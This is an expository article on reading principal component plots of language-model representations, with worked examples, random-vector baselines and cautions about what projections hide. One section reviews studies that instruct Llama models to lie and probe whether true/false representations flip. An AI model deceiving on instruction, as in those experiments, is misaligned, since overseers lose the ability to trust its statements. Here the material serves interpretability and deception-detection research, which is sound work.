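# Principal component plots of language-model representations, and the random baselines that test them

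## What a language model's representations are and how principal component analysis flattens them

A language model represents each word or word fragment in its input as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which it revises many times by arithmetic before it predicts a missing or upcoming word. A list of d numbers, called a vector, marks a point in a space of d dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. Researchers often study where these points lie to learn how a model handles grammar, meaning or word order. Nobody can see 4,096 dimensions, so they flatten the points onto a page, frequently with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling developed in the early twentieth century. Researchers have seen trees, grids, circles and clusters in the resulting plots, but PCA can produce the same shapes from vectors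 of random numbers, which makes the plots harder to interpret than they look.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google model that many later studies of representations examined. Its vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of Meta models with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In English text, their tokens average just under four characters.

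The model looks up each token in a table and fetches a starting vector, the token embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. In the transformer, the design behind BERT, Llama and nearly all their relatives, a layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: it adds to one token's vector a weighted sum of material computed from the vectors of other tokens. The second part, a small neural network called an MLP, works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector that is already there, so that after layer ℓ a token's vector is a running total:

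x(ℓ) = starting vector + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. A token's representation at a given layer is the vector the model has for it there. BERT-base, the smaller of the two BERT models, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and the largest model in its family has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per token.

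Because attention keeps adding material from the surroundings, the word "bank" has one representation in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. In BERT that material comes from both sides of the word. In models of the GPT and Llama type it comes only from earlier tokens. (The word "embedding" has a second use in this literature, borrowed from mathematics, where it means any placement of a set of items as points in a space.)

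The individual numbers in a representation usually have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation would change the numbers in each vector but preserve lengths, distances and angles, which is a good reason to study the arrangement of the points rather than their individual coordinates.

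### Why researchers plot them

Saving one vector per token per layer for a 1,000-token text in Llama-3.1-8B produces 32,000 vectors, or about 131 million numbers. Plotting them is the easiest way to get a first impression. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) is a typical example. They ran passages from old books through GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B and saved vectors at six points in every layer. In the PCA plots, the outputs of the attention and MLP parts occupied separate regions. The vectors GPT-2 uses to mark a token's position in the text formed a helix.

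The linear representation hypothesis also gives a theoretical reason to use PCA. It holds that a model stores a property such as gender or tense as a direction in the space, and that a representation is roughly a sum of such directions. In the standard example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". If the hypothesis is true, a method for finding important directions should find meaningful ones. Ning and colleagues stress that it is a hypothesis, and they cite work on features that do not fit a single direction. They also note that PCA assumes that high-variance directions are the meaningful ones, which can be false.

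### The procedure

The analyst first chooses the vectors by picking a model, a layer, texts and tokens. Each point in the final plot is often a class mean, which is the average of the representations of one word or label, for example over a hundred sentences that contain "Tuesday". Ning and colleagues average over text samples, positions or layers to remove one source of variation and bring out another. If every occurrence of a word equals a common vector plus its own independent deviation, then averaging 100 occurrences cuts the squared size of the deviation to a hundredth. This makes the plot much cleaner, but every statistic about it then describes the averages and leaves out the scatter of single occurrences.

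Some analysts also rescale every vector to length one, so that only its direction counts. This keeps a few very long vectors from dominating the plot. In GPT-2 and LLaMA, the first token of a text has such a vector.

The analyst then centres the chosen vectors by averaging them, coordinate by coordinate, and subtracting that average from each, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin.

The third step is to find the directions. Write X for the table of centred data, with one row per point and one column per coordinate, n rows in all. Take any direction a, a vector of length one. The variance of the data along a is aᵀSa, where S = XᵀX/(n − 1) is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction that makes this variance as large as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima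 (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the solution must satisfy

Sa = λa

so that a is an eigenvector of S, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the stretching factor λ is the variance along it. PC1 belongs to the largest λ. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to PC1, and so on down. The course notes of SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, give a two-dimensional case. Simulated heights of identical twins, with a correlation of 0.95, form a thin ellipse along the diagonal. PC1 runs along that diagonal, so it mixes both heights equally, and it carries 97.5% of the variance.

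The analyst then projects each point onto the plane containing PC1 and PC2. The point's coordinates in the plot are its inner products with the two directions (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results). No other plane lies closer to the points, measured by the sum of their squared distances from the plane. By Pythagoras, a point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of a part within the plane and a part perpendicular to it. Because the total is fixed, maximising the first part across all the points also minimises the second.

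Last, the analyst reports the explained variance, which is the share of the total squared spread that lies along each component. It equals the component's λ divided by the sum of all the λ's. Jolliffe and Cadima plot nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, and the first two components account for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance. They call 70% a common, if subjective, cut-off for how much to keep. PC1 in their example is plainly the overall size of a tooth, because the nine measurements have names and all enter PC1 with the same sign. The coordinates of a residual stream have no names, so whoever interprets a plot of them must rely on the shape of the cloud and the labels of the points.

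The sign of each component is arbitrary, because if a solves the equation, so does −a. Two programs may therefore return mirror images of the same plot. Many statisticians also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the components. SOCR recommends this unless there is a specific reason against it, because otherwise a measurement in cubic millimetres would dominate one in cubic centimetres. There is a reason against it for a residual stream. The coordinates already share one scale, and the axes are arbitrary, so rescaling each axis separately would make the result depend on a choice of axes that has no bearing on what the model does.

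### Four points, worked in full

Take four points in three dimensions and call them A, B, C and D.

| Point | Original position | Position in the plot (PC1, PC2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| B | (−3, 0, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| C | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| D | (0, −1, −1) | (0, −1) |

Each coordinate averages to zero, so the points are already centred. The squares of the first coordinates sum to 9 + 9 = 18, those of the second to 1 + 1 = 2, and those of the third to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The products of any two different coordinates sum to zero. For the first and third, the sum is 3 − 3 + 0 + 0 = 0. The covariance matrix therefore has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, 18/3, 2/3 and 4/3, and the components are the original axes, reordered by variance. PC1 is the first axis, with 18/24 of the variance (75%), PC2 is the third, with 4/24 (16.7%), and PC3 is the second, with 2/24 (8.3%).

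A plot of the first two components keeps 91.7% of the variance but puts C and D on exactly the same spot. They are 2 apart in the original space, but they differ only along the second axis, which the plot drops. As the SOCR notes observe, projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them. The distance between two points in the plot is therefore the minimum distance between them in the original space, and points that coincide in the plot may be far apart. In real models, the plot drops thousands of directions.

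The same four points show what centring does. Adding 10 to every second coordinate leaves the distances between the points unchanged, and standard PCA, which centres the data, returns the same plot. Without centring, the squares of the second coordinates add up to 100 + 100 + 121 + 81 = 402, against 18 and 4 for the other two coordinates. The second axis, which had the least variance, becomes the first component, with 94.8% of the total sum of squares, only because the points lie far from the origin. Ning and colleagues skip centring deliberately, to preserve the position of the origin. *Orthogonal projections of hypercubes* (2025) argues for measuring from the middle of the cube, whatever the average of the data, because the middle is a meaningful reference point. Such plots can be useful, but their percentages are not comparable with those of standard PCA.

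### The plot depends only on inner products

The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, and the inner product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. The table of inner products between all pairs of centred points is the Gram matrix, G = XXᵀ. For the four points it looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −8 | −1 | −1 |
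| B | −8 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

This table is enough to draw the plot. Its largest eigenvalue is 18, with eigenvector (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. Multiplying that eigenvector by √18 gives (3, −3, 0, 0), the four positions along PC1. The next eigenvalue is 4, with eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, and multiplying by √4 gives (1, 1, −1, −1), the positions along PC2.

The general proof takes two lines. Any table X factors as X = ULAᵀ, its singular value decomposition, where the columns of U and of A are perpendicular vectors of length one and L is a diagonal table of non-negative numbers in decreasing order. The columns of A are the principal directions, so the coordinates in the plot are XA = UL. And the Gram matrix is

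G = XXᵀ = UL(AᵀA)LUᵀ = UL²Uᵀ

since AᵀA is the identity. The eigenvectors of G are the columns of U, its eigenvalues are the squares of the entries of L, and A has vanished. G therefore fixes every coordinate in the plot and every percentage of explained variance. The only freedom left is to mirror the plot along a component or, if two components have exactly equal variance, to rotate it within the plane of those two.

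Distances contain the same information as the Gram matrix, and *Multidimensional Scaling for Big Data* (2020) gives the conversion in both directions. The squared distance between points i and j is G(i,i) + G(j,j) − 2G(i,j). For A and B that is 10 + 10 + 16 = 36, so they are 6 apart. The reverse conversion starts from the table of squared distances, subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adds the mean of the whole table, and multiplies the result by −½. For A and B the row and column means are both 16 and the overall mean is 12, so the result is −½(36 − 16 − 16 + 12) = −8, which matches their entry in the Gram matrix.

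In the 1950s the psychologist Warren Torgerson turned this conversion into a method for drawing a map when only the distances are known. The method, classical multidimensional scaling, computes G from the squared distances and then gets coordinates from G's eigenvectors, as above. Applied to straight-line distances, it always gives the same plot as PCA. *Generalized Biplots for Multidimensional Scaled Projections* (2017) warns that only the classical version matches PCA on such distances, although people often expect any method called multidimensional scaling to do so.

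A PCA plot of a model's representations therefore depends only on the distances between the chosen points. Rotating the residual stream leaves the plot unchanged, and so does replacing the model's vectors with any others that have the same distances, including vectors written by hand.

### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

Random vectors in high dimensions have an almost completely predictable Gram matrix. For two independent unit vectors in d dimensions, each equally likely to point in any direction, *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) suggests treating the first as the north pole. The cosine of the angle between them is then the second vector's coordinate along the polar axis. Because the second vector has length one, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean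 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

The typical cosine between two random directions is 0.58 in three dimensions, where random directions form all sorts of angles. For BERT-base, with d = 768, it is 0.036. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this figure as its baseline for chance similarity, since more than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108. For d = 4,096, the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the angle is typically within about one degree of a right angle. Some pairs have larger cosines when there are very many vectors. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about eight billion pairs, and if every token had a random vector of 4,096 numbers, the most similar pair would have a cosine of about 0.1.

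These figures apply to representations that use all d dimensions. Elhage and colleagues ran PCA on the token embeddings of large models and found that the embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions, so chance similarities between real representations can be larger than 1/√d.

Because independent random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, it is easy to build relations between sums of them, even though the vectors mean nothing. Let u, v and w be three independent random vectors of length one in 4,096 dimensions. The sums u + v and u + w have an inner product close to 1, because the inner product of u with itself is 1 and the others are close to 0. Each sum has a length of about √2, so the cosine between them is close to ½, about thirty times the typical chance value. This similarity arises only because both sums contain u. Someone who adds random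 vectors according to a plan can therefore control the Gram matrix almost exactly, and with it the plot. If the plan were a family tree, a sequence or a grid of neighbours, PCA would draw its outline even though no model had learned anything.

A trained model also builds its representations by adding vectors, and analysts add and average these representations further before plotting them. When does a shape in a principal component plot give evidence about what the model has learned?

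## What a two-dimensional plot keeps and what it hides

A shape in a plot is evidence about a model only if the shape also exists in the full space. Principal component analysis guarantees that some properties of the plot match the full space. For example, two points are never farther apart in the plot than in the full space, though they may be much closer. But the plot may leave out information the model uses. In experiments where researchers know what a network computes, the plot can omit half of it.

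### What the method guarantees

The plane closest to the points, which PC1 and PC2 span, also keeps as much as any plane can of the distances between them. When n points have their average at the origin, the squared distances between all pairs add up to n times the squared distances from the origin:

Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|² over all pairs = n × Σ |xᵢ|² over all points

This follows from multiplying out each squared distance, since the inner products cancel when the points average to zero. The same equation holds in the plot, so explained variance is also the share of the total squared distance between points that the plot preserves. For the four points A, B, C and D from the earlier example, the six squared distances add up to 96 in three dimensions and 88 in the plot, which is again 91.7%.

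That percentage is a total over all pairs, and the loss varies widely between them. Of the 8 units lost, 4 come from the pair C and D. Ibraheem (2014) proves that the loss for any pair has a limit, set by how badly the kept components reconstruct the two points. Put simply, the distance between two points can shrink by no more than the sum of their distances from the plane. C and D each lie 1 away from the plane, and the distance between them falls from 2 to 0, the most this limit allows. An analyst can therefore use each point's distance from the plane to identify which pairs may look closer in the plot than they are.

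If a straight line separates two groups on the plot, a flat boundary also separates them in the full space. But two groups that overlap completely on the plot may still be entirely separate in a direction that the plot drops.

A gap that looks large in the plot can be small compared with distances in the full space. Suppose two groups of points in 4,096 dimensions have centres at +1 and −1 on one axis, and every point also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every axis. Given enough points, PC1 finds the axis that separates the groups, and the plot shows two tight clusters, 20 standard deviations apart. But the noise adds up over 4,096 axes to a variance of about 41, against 1 for the difference between the groups, so PC1 explains only 2.4% of the variance. In the full space, two points from the same group are typically 9.05 apart, and two points from different groups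 9.27. The groups are real, and a flat boundary separates them almost without error, but the difference between them accounts for very little of the variation among the points. The explained variance is the only sign of this, so it is worth printing on the axes.

### A feature can matter while taking up little variance

PCA ranks directions by their variance, not by how much they affect the model's output. Suppose a later part of a model multiplies one coordinate of a representation by a weight and adds the result to its output. If the coordinate shrinks to a tenth of its size and the weight grows tenfold, the output stays the same. But the coordinate's variance falls to a hundredth of what it was, which could move it from the first component to the fiftieth.

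Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small four-layer network to compute two properties of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard property was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The two properties had the same role in the task, since each determined one output. The network learned both perfectly, including on lists that were not in its training data.

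In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a network's last layer before the outputs represented an easy property and a hard one. They predicted the layer's vectors from each property's value alone and recorded the share of variance explained, which was over 50% for the easy property and only around 5% for the hard one. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, sorted by the easy property, with no visible trace of the hard one. Anyone who had only this plot would conclude that the network computed just the easy property.

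They then kept only the top components of the layer. Two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy property, but accuracy on the hard property stayed at chance until they kept four. When they trained networks on more easy properties at once, the hard property moved to even later components. The network still used the hard property. By adding a suitable vector to the representations, they could reverse the network's answers about either property without changing its answers about the other, and the hard property needed a smaller vector.

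The order of learning explains part of the gap. The network learned the easy property almost at once, but the variance that property took up kept growing long afterward, and grew fastest while the network was improving on the hard one. Training the hard property first only narrowed the gap. The rest comes from the number of ways to compute the hard property. A network can work out "odd or even" through different intermediate steps, which leave different patterns and spread the variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard property first and also counted every pattern of its four entries, the gap disappeared.

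The variance a property took up also depended on the training data. A property present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In transformers, properties that the model had to output earlier generally took up more variance.

Simple features do not always dominate a representation, so assuming that they do cannot correct for this. ResNet image networks trained on pictures of single objects represented shape most strongly, although colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with Adam, a common optimiser, and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, ended up slightly favouring the hard property. Ignoring variance does not solve the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last layer, so most of the remaining directions are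 irrelevant to its behaviour. The plot correctly showed the easy property, which drove half of the network's answers, and was misleading only if read as a complete list of what the network represented.

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, found the same problem in language models. They gave models small binary trees with shuffled labels and asked for the shortest path from one node to another. They reduced the representations of the node labels in the model's final answer to 10 principal components, which held about 90% of the variance in most layers. They then trained simple predictors, called probes, on these reduced representations. One probe was trained to find a space of up to five dimensions in which straight-line distances match the number of steps between nodes. In the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the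 true values rose substantially when the researchers kept 50 components instead of 10. Some of the information about the tree was therefore in the small share of variance outside the first 10 components, and a plot of only two components leaves out even more.

However, including more components did not increase the influence on behaviour. Dawes and colleagues also deleted the directions that the probes had found and measured how far the model's output shifted. The shift was much smaller when 50 components were included. They think the extra directions mix task-relevant information with noise. This fits the results but leaves open how much of the extra information the model uses. Deleting the top six principal components of the node representations, without any probe, did more damage than deleting the six directions the probes had found, so variance was a fairly good guide to what the model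 needed in this task.

### A few long vectors, or a shared offset, can fill the plot

Variance is based on squared distances from the centre, so points far from it carry great weight. If 999 of 1,000 points lie about 1 unit from their common centre and the last lies 100 units away, the outlier contributes about 10,000 to the total squared spread and the others together contribute about 1,000. PC1 then points at the outlier and explains at least 90% of the variance, and the other 999 points appear as a dot at the edge of the plot.

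In GPT-2 and LLaMA, the first token's vector is so long that it is an outlier. Ning and colleagues found that nearly every token in LLaMA's vocabulary gets a very long vector when it comes first, so the effect does not depend on the special marker that normally opens a text. These vectors become long after a few layers and shrink again in the last ones. Because of this outlier, Ning and colleagues often leave the first position out. They had a similar problem when they plotted many layers together. Vectors grow longer from layer to layer, so the later layers obscured every other difference until the researchers rescaled all the vectors to length one.

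An offset that all points share does the same when the analyst omits centring, as it did with the four points. Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, compared two ways of summarising a sentence's tokens as one direction, their average and their first principal component. In BERT's last layer, the cosine between the two averaged 0.999 over 4,000 sentences from news articles, compared with about 0.015 for random vectors. They suggested that this explains why the average summarises a sentence so well. But the match was just as close for tokens drawn at random from unrelated sentences, and it held in the last few layers of untrained models with random weights.

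The likely cause is the way they shift the data. Their derivation makes each token's own coordinates add up to zero but doesn't subtract the average token from every token, so the average stays in the data. For BERT, they estimate that a token's vector has an inner product of 0.286 with itself and 0.110 with another token's vector, on a common scale. For an idealised sentence of 30 tokens, the table of inner products has 0.286 along the diagonal and 0.110 everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.286 + 29 × 0.110 = 3.48, and the eigenvector gives every token equal weight, so the first component is the average. It accounts for 41% of the total, and each of the 29 other components accounts for 2%.

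Subtracting the average token removes the large eigenvalue and leaves the others unchanged. The remaining 29 components then each explain 3.4% of the variance, so none stands out. Wang and colleagues obtained nearly the same match, a cosine of 0.999, from artificial vectors with random coordinates and a nonzero mean. When they set the mean to zero, the cosine fell to 0.16.

### Different data can have the same components

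PCA computes its directions from the covariance matrix alone, so any two datasets with the same covariance matrix have the same components and the same percentages of variance explained. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this with three sets of two-dimensional points that have the same principal components. The first is a single oval, normally distributed cloud, the second is several such clouds, and the third traces the outline of a dinosaur. The components fully describe the single cloud, but they miss that the dinosaur's points follow a line.

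A scatter plot of two-dimensional data would still show the dinosaur, because it drops no dimensions. With more dimensions, the covariance matrix also determines which plane is plotted, and that plane can miss structure. For example, suppose two tight groups sit at +1 and −1 on a third axis, while all points vary widely and without pattern on the first two, with a variance of 4 on each. The plot of PC1 and PC2 explains 8/9 (89%) of the variance but shows one shapeless cloud, because the groups are separated perfectly, but only along the third axis, which the plot omits.

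A two-dimensional plot can also hide the shape of a curve. Suppose a text's tokens lie in order along a helix with a radius of 1 and five turns that each rise by 0.1. The first two components explain 98% of the variance, and plotting them gives a circle. Tokens a full turn apart land on almost the same spot, so a reader would mistake the sequence for a cycle that repeats five times. The order of the turns is in the remaining 2%. The helix of GPT-2's position vectors extends over many dimensions, so Ning and colleagues plotted all 15 pairs of the first six components to show it.

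### What UMAP and t-SNE offer instead

Two popular alternatives, UMAP and t-SNE, find which points are close neighbours in the full space and then arrange the points on the page so that neighbours stay together. Because they don't project the points onto a flat plane, they can unroll a curve or separate groups that a flat projection would lay on top of each other. Dyer and Kording note that a related method, Isomap, would show the dinosaur to be a single line.

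In exchange, the analyst loses PCA's guarantee about distances. A wide gap between two clusters in a UMAP or t-SNE plot may be narrow in the full space, and the axes no longer represent directions in the model. Ning and colleagues used PCA whenever they wanted to see the shape that token positions form, because UMAP does not meaningfully preserve such shapes.

UMAP also involves chance and has settings to adjust, such as how many neighbours to consider. Ning and colleagues chose theirs largely by trial and error. When they repeated their runs as a check, the outputs of attention and MLP parts fell into separate regions every time, which makes that finding more credible. In some runs on LLaMA, though, a few points landed so far out that nearly all the others ended up in a small area of the plot. Long vectors could not have caused this, because the researchers compared vectors by angle alone.

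Methods such as t-SNE are also biased towards easy features. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues with one easy and one hard feature, t-SNE showed the hard one somewhat better than PCA did. When they added enough easy features, the hard one was difficult to find in the t-SNE plots too, while the easy ones formed extremely clear clusters. Dyer and Kording add that flexible methods can produce structure that isn't in the data. They mention jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotating patterns in brain recordings. Other researchers have shown that it finds rotations in data that have none.

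### Two clouds for true and false statements

Safety researchers would like to tell from a model's representations whether it treats a statement as true, since what it writes may be dishonest. They can start by giving the model many true and false statements, saving one vector for each, and colouring the points in a PCA plot by truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and found that simple true and false statements formed separate clouds. For further evidence, they trained probes on one set of statements and tested them on others, and they altered representations to make a model treat false statements as true.

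In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) reused the city statements from that work, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge each one "True" or "False" while instructing it to be honest, to be deceptive, or neither. The vectors came from the last token before the answer. In all three conditions, the clouds of true and false statements began to separate at layer 8, could almost be divided by a straight line by layer 14, and stayed apart through the last layer, 32.

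The same procedure failed on two more varied collections, one of claims written by the language model GPT-3 and one of assorted facts. True and false statements formed a single mixed cloud at every layer. But probes trained on the simple statements predicted the model's answers on these collections with some success, so the information was present. Long and colleagues suggest that differences in vocabulary and grammar take up the leading components when sentences are longer and more varied. The city statements all follow one template and differ little in these ways, so the clear separation in their plot is largely due to the choice of sentences.

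It is also unclear what the two clouds represent. The model judged 97% of the simple affirmative statements correctly under the honest instruction, but only 10% under the deceptive one. A statement's truth therefore almost always matches the model's upcoming answer in the honest case and is usually the opposite of it in the deceptive case. Splitting the points by either property would give nearly the same two clouds, with the colours swapped in the deceptive case. The probes do not settle which property the clouds reflect, because they were trained to predict the answer the model was instructed to give. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives a deceptive instruction and that later layers only switch the answer, but they acknowledge that the probes cannot prove this.

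*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence because it compares honest and lying runs directly. At each layer, the researchers computed the difference between the average representations of true and false statements, once for each instruction, and took the cosine between the two differences. The differences were roughly parallel in the layers where true and false statements first separate, perpendicular further on, and nearly opposite in late layers. This pattern held across many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie.

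The analysis included only runs in which the model followed its instruction, so in the lying runs every true statement led to the answer "False". In late layers, the difference between true and false statements pointed in opposite directions in the honest and lying runs, as expected if those layers sorted statements by the coming answer rather than by truth. The simplest reading is that the clouds reflect truth in the earlier layers and the answer in the later ones. Running PCA separately on the honest and lying vectors could hide this reversal, because both plots would show two clouds and the sign of a component is arbitrary.

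The rotation is not specific to lying, since it also appeared when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. When Yang and colleagues copied the activity of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones, both the model's answers and the rotation shifted towards those of the lying runs. They conclude that the answers and the rotation have a common cause, but do not claim that the rotation produces the lie.

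Negation complicates matters further. One of the probes that Long and colleagues use, which they take from earlier work by Lennart Bürger and others, describes a statement's representation as

x = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for one that contains "not". The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. The two clouds of affirmative statements differ along t_G + t_P, and those of negated statements along t_G − t_P. If t_P is twice as long as t_G and perpendicular to it, the cosine between these two directions is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. A plot of affirmative statements alone would still show two perfect clouds, but anyone who used their direction to judge negated statements would be wrong more often than right.

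Two separate clouds in a plot show that some prominent feature divides the data, but not which feature it is. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made this case in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They found that methods meant to find a model's knowledge in its representations without labels picked out whatever feature was most prominent. For instance, when the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random, the methods could sort the prompts by that word.

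### Layers, wording, components and colours

A researcher can choose from many plots of the same model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so plotting 15 pairs of components at each layer gives 480 plots for a single set of texts. Changing the token position or the rescaling gives more. If each of the 480 plots had a 1% chance of looking structured by accident, we would expect about five to look structured.

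The conclusion a researcher draws can depend on which layer they plot. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that lying would appear to leave the true–false direction unchanged in a plot of an early layer, but reverse it in a plot of a late one. The choice of component pair matters too. When Ning and colleagues plot the early components for LLaMA, token positions form a long tail leading into a dense cloud, but the later components show only a formless cloud. The tail's absence from the later plots doesn't make it less real, but a reader who sees only one panel cannot know how many others lack it.

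The wording of the texts can produce clusters too. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) rewrote 653 descriptions of emotional difficulties in several styles and plotted the models' representations of them. In one model, Phi-3.5-mini, texts in the style of a medical record formed a fairly isolated cluster. These texts begin with phrases like "Patient reports", while most of the other versions contain "I've been feeling", so the cluster may reflect little more than vocabulary. Vocabulary was also a strong predictor of how the models would respond. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs in the prompts reached an accuracy of 0.89 to 0.94. Probes on the models' representations reached 0.73 to 0.83, but on a harder test, which used a style absent from their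 training data.

Analysts colour the points by label only after PCA has placed them. This is a strength, because PCA cannot fit the arrangement to the labels as a probe can. But an analyst can try one label after another until one matches a visible division, and any property that correlates with the real cause of the division will match it about as well. Shuffling the labels shows whether a match is better than chance, but not which of several correlated properties causes the division.

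Sometimes researchers use the labels to choose a subspace before they run PCA. The opening figure of *H-Probes* shows a path through a tree, plotted on the first two principal components of a subspace selected with probes for its fit to the tree. We should therefore expect the plot to bear some resemblance to a tree. Dawes and colleagues guard against this in their measurements by using examples held out from training and comparing the results with those of probes tested on shuffled nodes.

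### Plots as illustrations

Many researchers know about these problems and do not base their claims on the plots. Yang and colleagues draw their figures with PCA but compute every cosine and every measure of separation between true and false in the full residual stream, so that their results do not depend on PCA. Bedoui and colleagues put their plots in an appendix and call them exploratory. Long and colleagues use PCA mainly for illustration and measure with probes and other tools. Plots used this way are hard to object to. They take seconds to make, have no settings to tune, and make mistakes such as a forgotten first token quick to spot.

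Separation in the full space can also mislead. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 4,097 points into any two groups, even if the labels are assigned by coin flip, unless the points are specially aligned. Perfect separation of a few thousand statements is therefore uninformative unless the boundary also works on new ones. Yang and colleagues tested theirs on statements held back from training, and Long and colleagues also tested theirs on held-back topics.

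A plot can also influence the result by suggesting what to measure. Researchers often confirm that a direction matters by altering it and watching the model's behaviour change, but as Lampinen and colleagues observe, they usually choose the direction using PCA, regression or clustering. The experiment can then show that the direction matters, but it cannot rule out that other things matter too. When PCA failed, Long and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These revealed differences between honest and deceptive instructions that the plots had not shown. But sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the representation with a small squared error, so they too favour features with high variance.

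## What fully random vectors look like after PCA

The simplest baseline for a principal component plot is a set of unrelated points. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) uses one as a control. It plots vectors derived from BERT for the words of "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels" beside three artificial arrangements of the same words. Two of these follow the sentence's grammatical tree, and the third is completely random. The paper gives no formula for the random arrangement, but according to a companion note, *bert tree*, the words are placed independently at random.

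A fully random embedding gives each of n items a vector of d numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. This variance makes the average squared length of the vectors 1. A different variance would only change the scale of the plot.

### A few points in many dimensions

Two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular when d is large, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between them is close to 1 + 1 = 2. The distance is about 1.41, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, as small as the typical cosine. SOCR shows the same effect for 300 points scattered evenly through a cube. The standard deviation of their distances falls from 47% of the mean in two dimensions to 1.9% in 1,000 dimensions, where the farthest pair is only 16% farther apart than the closest.

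Any n points that are all equally far apart form a regular simplex, a shape in n − 1 dimensions such as an equilateral triangle (n = 3) or a regular tetrahedron (n = 4). Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005), in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data*, proved that a fixed number of random points approaches this shape as the dimension grows. When they drew ten random triangles in each of several spaces, the triangles varied widely in shape in two dimensions, were fairly close to equilateral in 20, and were almost identical in 20,000. Nearly all the remaining randomness is in the simplex's orientation. The result also holds for non-normal distributions, provided the coordinates have no extreme outliers and depend only weakly on one another.

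A regular simplex of n points has the same variance in every direction it occupies, so each of its n − 1 components explains 1/(n − 1) of the variance. For 16 items that is 6.7% each, or 13.3% for a plot of two components. Randomly drawn vectors give slightly more, because PCA picks the directions in which the sample happens to vary most. With 16 items in 768 dimensions, the first two components explain about 16 or 17%.

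These shares are high when there are few items. Two components of a fully random embedding explain 29% of the variance for the eight words of the sentence about barrels, 33% for the seven days of the week, and 100% for any three items. An explained variance of 40% for seven class means is therefore only 7 percentage points above the random baseline.

Because the components explain about the same variance, the plot shows the simplex from an arbitrary direction. The points form a rough, round cloud, and their arrangement changes with each random draw. With 16 items, two points are typically about 0.5 apart in the plot, and some pairs nearly touch. In the full space every pair is about 1.4 apart, so items that look like neighbours in the plot are no closer there than items on opposite edges.

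### How a plan for adding vectors becomes a plot

The fully random embedding is the simplest case of a general recipe. Take k independent random vectors of the kind just defined and write them as the rows of a table E, with k rows and d columns. Build each point as a fixed weighted sum of these vectors, and write the weights for point i in row i of a second table M, the mixing matrix. All the points together are then

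X = ME

Artificial trees, random walks and grids of neighbours can all take this form, and they differ only in M. The table of inner products between the points is

XXᵀ = M(EEᵀ)Mᵀ ≈ MMᵀ

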